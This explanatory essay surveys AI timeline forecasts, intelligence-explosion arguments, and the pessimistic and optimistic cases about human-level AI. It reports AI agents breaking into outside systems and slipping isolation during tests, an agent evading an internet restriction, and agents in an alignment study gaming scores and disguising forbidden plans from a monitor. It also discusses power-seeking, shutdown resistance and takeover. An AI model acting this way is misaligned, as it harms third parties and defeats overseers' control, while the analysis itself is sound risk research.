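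The AI Futures Project has predicted progress that was too fast in some respects and too slow in others. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI research taking off in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median forecast had slipped to 2028 by then, though he still thought 2027 the most likely single year. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. By November 2026 they calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

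A forecast that is too late is harder to prove wrong than one that is too early, so a list of failed predictions will contain more that were too early, even if forecasters err equally in both directions. Simon's prediction failed in 1985. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that machines recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans were well over 100 years away, and nobody can prove him right before 2117. He had added "conscious" to the question himself, which makes it much harder to settle. In the same article, the economist Robin Hanson allowed two to four centuries if nobody managed to emulate a brain, while Ray Kurzweil said 2029. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and that forecast also remains open until 2040.

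### Where the forecasters part

Forecasters disagree about whether current methods are enough to reach human level. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, says that 52.4 per cent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4 per cent were sure that existing methods would be enough. Yet 66 per cent thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18 per cent thought both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is already here or less than five years away. Some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon, so people who think one is necessary don't always expect AGI to be distant. The sample is small, and a few of the answers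 may be careless.

The 2027 forecasts differ from the later ones mainly over whether AI will speed up AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a researcher's, that would be equivalent to having nearly seven times the staff, yet METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has only about doubled. The two figures come from different companies, and extra staff would still have to share the same computers, but the figures suggest that a lot of agent effort produces rather little progress.

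How much more it will yield depends largely on what Lifland and colleagues call research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI carries out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. It also notes that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

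There is also a delay between a machine's existence and its effects. The RAND study distinguishes the first time a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and from any transformation of society. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, Portfolio reports, while the public's median is 10 per cent. Forecasts of use are the relevant ones for an accountant worried about her job, but for someone worried about what a system might do inside the laboratory, the date the capability first exists matters most, and it could pass without the public knowing.

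### How much confidence a date deserves

No single year deserves much confidence. The RAND study points out that the field has no settled forecasts of AGI to check its methods against, and that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data. The AI Impacts date moved by 12 years between 2022 and 2023. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months.

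All three updates to the AI Impacts survey have moved the forecast date earlier, which suggests that researchers have been slow to react to new evidence. A forecaster who can tell that next year's evidence will probably bring her date forward should bring it forward now. The latest answers also predate two years of rapid progress, so it is reasonable to expect that the same people would give a date earlier than 2042 today, though there is less reason to assume that they would all say 2027.

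The evidence is consistent with machines matching the full range of human intellectual work within ten years, or only after several decades. The record of forecasting doesn't justify giving either possibility less than about a one in ten chance. People may also change the date by acting on a forecast. If a forecast alarms governments into pausing development, it will look wrong afterwards, even if it was right about what would have happened without the pause.

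The shortest forecasts will be tested soon. The case for an imminent takeoff will be much weaker if, by the end of 2028, no company has deliberately slowed down and the leading companies still depend on human researchers to choose their experiments. If a company no longer needs human researchers for this by then, forecasts for the 2040s and 2050s will look far too late.

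## The pessimistic case: how human-level machines could end in catastrophe

Billions of human-level intelligences already share the planet, so it isn't obvious why adding some artificial ones should be a catastrophe. Pessimists about the outcome answer that machines wouldn't stay at human level for long, and that nobody knows how to give far more capable machines the aims people would want them to have. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make one of the bleakest versions of this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, an article on the book's website, they summarise it roughly as follows:

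1. Researchers are trying to build AIs far more intelligent than any human, and at some point they will probably succeed.
2. Current methods give people very little control over what sort of future those AIs will steer towards.
3. The AIs could steer in many different directions, and most of them are bad.

To get from there to everyone dying, they also need to show that people couldn't stop such a machine in time.

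### Why machines might not stay at human level

A person takes twenty or thirty years to become a good engineer. Once a machine can do an engineer's work, its owner can copy it in minutes, run as many copies as the available chips allow, and later move them to faster chips. This would matter even if the machine never became more intelligent. Companies already run many copies of systems that fall short of human level. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Adding copies only helps so much, because they compete for the same chips and share the same blind spots.

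Good's 1965 argument, which Chalmers quotes, is about quality instead. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

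Chalmers divides the route to superintelligence into two steps. The first, extension, goes from a machine of average human ability to one more intelligent than any human. It works if the method that produced the first machine is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent machines. Ordinary human reproduction isn't extendible, and brain emulation may not be either, since a more accurate copy of a brain wouldn't be more intelligent than the original. Machine learning seems more likely to be extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Someone could reject this step by arguing that human intelligence is at or near a limit, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached one.

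Language models give a better reason for doubt. They learn largely from what people have written, and improving them may become harder once they have absorbed it. Training by reward avoids this problem mainly where software can check the answers.

The amplification step goes from there to superintelligence. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designed a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine, assuming that intelligence can be meaningfully compared in ratios.

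Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to this. If a 10 per cent gain made possible a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines would level off about 21 per cent above the starting point. He doubts this would happen, because fairly small differences in human ability seem to make large differences to what people design. His example is Turing, who helped create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

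The example isn't very convincing, because Turing worked at the start of a new field, when large discoveries remained. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. They conclude that Good's explosion might not follow even if machines could do all AI research.

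### How strong the feedback is now

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own AI research its model Claude does. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led under 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

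Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for measuring this share, and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI carries a risk. The 26% figure measures who leads the work, not how quickly research advances. If Claude leads the easiest quarter of the work, the other three quarters could still take as long as before.

Anthropic's public risk report in August estimated that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version gave a less certain estimate, with a central figure just below two and a statement that the company might plausibly have exceeded it. METR's November estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled doesn't contradict this, since METR was describing October and attributes only part of the acceleration to AI.

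METR's estimate is uncertain even as a measure of past progress. It comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reasonable changes to the analysis give between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger.

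Outsiders can't check most of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a good reason if rapid progress is dangerous, but it would also suit a company that wanted to protect its trade secrets.

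Doubling the rate of progress is not an explosion. In an explosion, each improvement has to produce another at least as large, without any extra staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a condition:

r × e × c > 1

Here e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index, r is how much a proportional increase in effort improves algorithms, and c is how many points a proportional improvement in algorithms adds. They estimate r at about 1 and c at about 6.5, so e has to be more than about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Algorithms then become about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds roughly another point, and the cycle repeats without weakening.

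Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than the Claude model of February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. That works out to 9 per cent a point, compounded, though the fourfold claim is probably too high. At 9 per cent, one point of progress leads to about another 0.6 of a point, then a third of a point, and all the gains after the first point add up to less than one and a half points. AI would still speed up research, but the process wouldn't sustain itself.

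But the figure may be rising quickly. By October, Anthropic staff who used its most capable unreleased model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If productivity really did double, and the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than the older one, the recent gain would be above 15 per cent a point. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. So the calculation gives some reason to think no explosion had begun by September, but very little reason to think none will begin soon. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule one out.

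Bottlenecks could slow the process down. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become one at Anthropic. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole can go at most ten times as fast, however fast the machines are. Researchers could also run short of computing power for experiments. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it changed its view several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the conclusion.

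*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the pace of self-improvement also depends on the delay before an improvement leads to better research. If this is right, a strong feedback loop with a delay of several years would leave people plenty of time to react. Anthropic's delay looks much shorter, since the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

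An explosion might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration first in tasks that software can check, such as coding and mathematics, and perhaps not in messier work. Chalmers similarly argued in 2010 that an ability that improves itself matters to us only if other abilities we care about increase with it. But success at breaking into computers is also easy to check, so even a narrow explosion could be dangerous.

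### Why capability need not bring good aims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a system could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. If so, even a very intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is right and do it. Making a chess program stronger, for example, helps it find better ways to win but does not make it more likely to let a child win.

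Developers can't write good aims into a neural network, because nobody writes its weights. They can only reward answers that a grader marks as good, and where the grader can't tell an honest system from one that produces whatever the grader likes, both earn the same reward. Training therefore selects for behaviour the grader rates as good, which is not quite the behaviour developers want. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is the kind of result one would expect when the two differ.

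Stuart Russell's argument, which MIRI quotes, begins with the same gap. If an objective mentions only some of the things we care about, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a freight company tells its planning system to minimise fuel and delivery times. The system sends every lorry through the villages at three in the morning, because the roads are empty and nobody mentioned noise. A human planner would have known to consider noise without being told. MIRI's own example of harm without malice is Knight Capital, a firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty trading software.

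Russell adds that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in operation and to acquire computing power and other resources, because these help with whatever task it has. Bostrom makes the same argument about a wide range of final goals. On this view, a machine with a harmless goal could come to treat people as obstacles or as competitors for resources it needs.

Yudkowsky and Soares think good outcomes are a very small fraction of the possible ones. They compare expecting a good outcome to predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. People could invent hundreds of stories in which this happens, but it is far too specific to happen unless something powerful is steering towards it.

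The number of possible bad outcomes isn't a measure of how likely they are. Most ways of stacking bricks don't make a house, but builders regularly produce houses because they don't stack bricks at random. Developers don't choose a machine's goals at random either. They train it on human writing and reward it for being helpful.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a builder can see whether a wall is straight, while developers mostly see how a system behaves in tests. A system might behave well in every test and then act differently once it has far more power than it had in testing. This is a serious worry, and nobody can safely give a system that much power just to see what it does. But how likely it is depends on how far training misses its target and whether alignment research can narrow the gap, and we can't determine either by counting the possible goals.

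### Whether the argument gives machines human drives

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that machines will remain tools for the coming centuries because nobody will be able to make them human enough to be malevolent. People want power and fear death because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and machines have no such ancestry. Chalmers concedes that describing machines as having goals and values may be "a sort of anthropomorphism".

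MIRI replies that a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone, just as an invasive species can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them. But the comparison partly supports the critics, because an invasive species descends from organisms that natural selection favoured for surviving and spreading, and machines have no such history.

Russell's argument doesn't depend on such a history. If an agent has six months to move a hospital's records to new software and someone shuts it down in the second week, the records won't get moved. An agent that plans ahead and takes account of the people around it will therefore rate being shut down as a bad outcome, even if it feels no fear, unless its objective makes shutdown acceptable.

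Developers can try to design objectives that discourage an agent from seeking power or resisting shutdown, for instance by rewarding it for stopping when someone tells it to. They can also keep tasks too short for extra resources to be useful. A chess program doesn't resist being unplugged, because it calculates only what happens on the board. Power-seeking is therefore a danger in systems that plan over long periods, know a lot about the world, and have objectives without the right limits, rather than an automatic result of intelligence. Companies are deliberately building systems with the first two features, because customers want agents that can complete long projects.

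### What AI agents did in 2026

During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not find until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out.

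At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI's agents also probed American government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training of its most capable models.

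OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The Hugging Face attack fits one part of the pessimists' argument well. The agents attacked another company's systems as a means to an end, without being asked to, and cooperated across barriers meant to separate them. The attack also undermines the assumption that a developer will always know what its agents are doing. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the attack, and about three months passed between the first of Anthropic's breaches and its disclosure. An agent that was trying to stay hidden would presumably be harder to find.

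The incidents are much weaker evidence that machines will try to take over. In the cases at Hugging Face and Anthropic, the developers were testing the agents' ability to break into computers, so hacking was part of the task. METR's explanation involves curiosity about a scoring system, not a plan for the world outside the test. About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join in. People eventually discovered what had happened, and OpenAI was still able to stop a training run and withhold a model. For a catastrophe to happen, agents would have to keep going after people tried to stop them and gain control of something people can't do without.

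A machine in a data centre depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, so destroying them would soon destroy the machine. Pessimists can answer that it would behave well until robots could do this work, or would pay people who didn't know they were working for it. But it would then have to hide its intentions for years while people and other AI systems looked for signs of trouble. Chalmers allows that other advanced systems might keep a dangerous one in check, provided it wasn't the first. The claim that nobody could stop a misaligned machine is therefore far more plausible if there is a sudden intelligence explosion than if several companies make gradual progress in parallel.

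### Obedient machines in the wrong hands

A machine that does exactly what its owner wants could also cause a catastrophe. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence is itself dangerous, even in a well-aligned machine. He points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which already faces threats of its own making. The comparison is unfair, because he compares a whole group of related species with a single species, and picks lineages that we know survived. But he is right that people have used their intelligence to create dangers, such as nuclear weapons, that no other animal could.

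Chalmers imagines a "singularity bomb", a machine designed to destroy the planet, or a particular population, and to create ever more intelligent successors with the same aim. In a less exotic case, a small group could use AI to help it make a weapon or attack essential services. The harm would depend on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Protecting a whole population against a new disease takes much longer than repairing faulty software, which a company can sometimes do within hours.

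Seizing power might become easier too. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some may refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in 1991 failed partly because troops wouldn't storm the parliament. Machines could do the work of surveillance, administration and eventually policing without the risk of refusal. The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself warns of authoritarian surveillance and targeted manipulation in a future where a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or more.

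Rivals with similar machines could resist, and a public that saw what was coming could too. This protection is weaker when progress is fast. If progress is twice as fast as before, a six-month lead is worth as much as a one-year lead used to be. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that rapid change could briefly give political elites extra power, which they could use to take control of institutions before new rules were in place.

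### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that catastrophe could come without a coup or rebellion. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Employers have to pay workers because they need their labour, and governments have to keep citizens fairly content because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines do this work better and more cheaply, those reasons disappear, even if every machine obeys its owner.

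Each step could make sense for whoever takes it. A firm that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human analysts may fall behind its rivals. Losses in one area also make it harder to resist losses in another, because people with little economic power have less influence over the laws that might protect them. Eventually, people might be unable to recover control even if most wanted to. Kulveit and colleagues count that as a catastrophe whether or not it leads to extinction.

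The monitoring of Anthropic's agents shows on a small scale how human involvement can shrink for good reasons. Mint reports that one automated system flags about 100,000 records of the agents' activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these reach a person. Nobody could carefully read 100,000 records a week, so this is probably better than asking people to try. But people see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged records, and they rely on machines to choose which.

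People can keep their influence without being economically useful, at least while their country still needs other people's work. Most pensioners don't work, yet they own property and vote, and politicians take great care not to offend them. But they live in countries that depend on working people, many of whom are their children. Some governments that live off oil rely little on taxes and feel less need to answer to their citizens. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil, perhaps because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. Even so, its government needed Norwegians as police officers, soldiers and civil servants. A government with sufficiently capable machines might not need people in those jobs.

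## The optimistic case: why the outcome could be good or undramatic

Some optimists expect human-level machines to bring enormous benefits. Others mainly argue that people can keep the machines under control, or that AI will spread slowly enough for everyone to adjust. Some of these views conflict. If AI needs decades to change most industries, for example, it is unlikely to cure most diseases within ten years.

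### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is one of the most detailed accounts of the benefits. Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, imagines a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, order materials and direct experiments. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

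Amodei then asks what would still limit progress if intelligence were plentiful. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory may gain little from more thinking. Experiments have to wait for cells and animals to grow. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, laws and habits change slowly, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He therefore rejects the idea that such machines would transform the world within days.

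Amodei still expects the machines to speed up biology a great deal, because he thinks much of its progress depends on a few discoveries. About once a year, a discovery such as the gene-editing method CRISPR gives biologists a powerful new way to measure or alter living things, and he guesses that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Scientists had also known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. Amodei concludes that machines could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that they could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments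 take time.

The CRISPR example is weak because it relies on hindsight. Biologists knew many odd facts about bacteria in the 1980s, and most of them presumably haven't led to anything comparable. A machine might have suggested CRISPR much earlier, but along with many ideas that didn't work, and researchers would have had to test them all.

Tests on patients are another obstacle. If a treatment takes four years to design and eight to test, designing it ten times as fast would cut the total only from 12 years to 8.4. But machines could design hundreds of treatments at once, so patients would wait about eight years and then get many of them together. Amodei also thinks testing is slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

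Some of his predictions go beyond what a compressed century would deliver. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, and thinks a reduction of 95 per cent or more is possible. At 2 per cent a year, that would take 148 years. A hundred years would cut the rate to about 13 per cent of its current level, which would still be a wonderful result. His suggestion that lifespans might double to 150 years is more doubtful. He acknowledges that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century mostly because fewer children died. Nobody can check within ten years that a drug lets people live to 150, so researchers would need a reliable early sign of slower ageing.

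Ray Kurzweil expects exponential growth in technology to make food, health care and manufactured goods very cheap, so that people who lost their jobs to machines wouldn't need much money. City Journal reports his observation that the project to read the human genome had finished only 1 per cent of the job after seven years, but completed the rest in another seven because its output doubled every year. But the genome project had a single, well-defined quantity to increase. Cheaper computing doesn't create more land in central London, and a person without wages would still have to pay rent.

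### What AI had discovered by autumn 2026

The benefits should appear early in mathematics, because mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A month earlier, it had claimed that the same model produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

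Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Anyone can rerun the check, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI about the logic. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and judge whether the result is interesting. The other manuscripts have no such check, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI warned they could contain errors. Not all 722 can therefore be counted as confirmed discoveries. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems is better confirmed, but it is evidence of skill at problems whose answers the setters already knew.

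The evidence from biology is weaker. Reuters reported in September that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The system may well be real, since another group was already working on it, but it is unclear how much Claude contributed to the discovery. AlphaFold, which won its creators a Nobel Prize, is a much stronger example of what AI can do for biology, but it is a narrow system and doesn't run a laboratory.

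These results support Amodei's claim that machines can do difficult intellectual work. They don't yet test his claim about medicine, which depends on how quickly that work leads to treatments.

### Why Amodei now wants to go more slowly

Even if Amodei is right about the benefits, it doesn't follow that developers should hurry. He wrote in 2024 that he concentrated on the risks because they were the only obstacle to a very good future. In January 2026, he used the same definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* to discuss its dangers. By June, he was complaining in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions moved far too slowly to keep up.

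In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow down. He gave two reasons: OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

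Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn from them. He believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

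He still writes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On his view, a delay would therefore do real harm. Suppose that a catastrophe would deprive people of a hundred years of these benefits. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. This calculation treats everyone's years as interchangeable, even though people who die during the delay would get none of the later benefits, but it shows how someone can expect enormous benefits and still want to wait.

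Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

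Amodei also has a commercial interest. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing. A slowdown could also help the leading companies keep their lead. These interests are a reason to check his claims about the pace of progress, which outsiders can only partly do, but they don't show that extra time for safety work would be useless.

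### Whether people can keep control

City Journal collects several arguments that machines will remain under control. The psychologist Steven Pinker says engineers don't build products that pursue a single goal at any cost. Carmakers, for example, build cars to get somewhere quickly but also fit brakes. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, thinks people clever enough to build superintelligent machines wouldn't give them terrible objectives and no safeguards. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, says education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He doubts that a machine could master moral philosophy and never use it to question an absurd aim.

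Robin Hanson argues that a runaway machine could kill everyone only if several things happened together. A well-tested tool would have to become an agent with plans of its own, its behaviour would have to change drastically as it improved, and its owners' tests would have to miss the change or catch it too late. Each of these could happen, but anyone who thinks the whole story is likely must think each part is likely.

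The events of 2026 weaken Pinker's and LeCun's argument more than Hanson's, because OpenAI had safeguards and its agents got round them. A fuse works because an electrical fault doesn't look for another route, whereas an agent that developers have rewarded for finishing difficult tasks may look for one. But people found out what the agents were doing and were able to stop them, and Hanson's runaway machine would have to prevent people from doing either.

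A fraudster may understand why fraud is wrong and commit it anyway, so Aaronson's point about education, though appealing, offers only limited reassurance. Developers need training methods that make a machine act on good aims, not just understand them.

### An experiment with automated safety researchers

Machines might help to find those methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. These included deception, power seeking, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and helping with disguised harmful requests. Most of those models were very small by current standards, with two to seven billion weights.

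For each kind of failure, the process went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring agent read the code and rejected methods that used test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and separate software scored it.
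5. All five agents could see the results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40 to 85 out of 100 would have closed 75 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage across three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 60 per cent but its geometric mean would be zero, so an agent couldn't do well by ignoring a difficult benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

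The agents reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every case. In a separate week-long test, agents also reduced all ten failures at once in a model with 72 billion weights.

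The comparison with people is less impressive. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents' best methods beat theirs on all seven failures they worked on. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six human proposals closed an average of 20 per cent. It also reports that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Cost may matter more in practice, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150.

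Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts produced a winning method. The monitor often caught the agents because they wrote down their plans, which future models may not do.

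### Whether the methods would work on stronger machines

People will eventually need to align systems more capable than the ones helping them. Chen and colleagues tested an early case of this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet brought the model's alignment score to 65 per cent using about 2,400 training examples. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

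However, Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours improving its score on the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the audit covered only the ten failures. The two models were also just two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training by reward.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute raise a deeper objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the AI agents doing it is trying to deceive them. Since nobody can safely test a very capable machine by giving it real power, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it shows. People are often bad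 at such judgements, and agents trained to win their approval will tend to make mistakes that people don't notice.

Separate pieces of evidence may also share a flaw. Suppose five tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous system. All five will miss it one time in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of one model design all the tests.

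In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here the first clear sign of a mistake could be the catastrophe itself. That seems to be the strongest objection to relying on automated safety research, and the August study doesn't answer it, since it dealt only with failures researchers already knew how to measure. But the study gives optimists some support, because if machines can reduce the known failures with little human effort, people will have more time to look for the unknown ones.

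### AI as a normal technology

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology". Prospect reports that Narayanan expects it to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, neither of which created a new species or forced people to completely rebuild their laws, economies and politics.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a technology from its use. In a set of slides, Narayanan describes four stages, with an example of each. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. A company turns it into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. A few people start using the product, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Much later, people and organisations change how they work to take advantage of it. The first stage can be very fast, while the last takes decades. Factory owners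 began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but much of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after they had rearranged their buildings and jobs around them.

The theory that AI is a normal technology does not assume that models will stop improving. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns that people who accepted the theory because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it.

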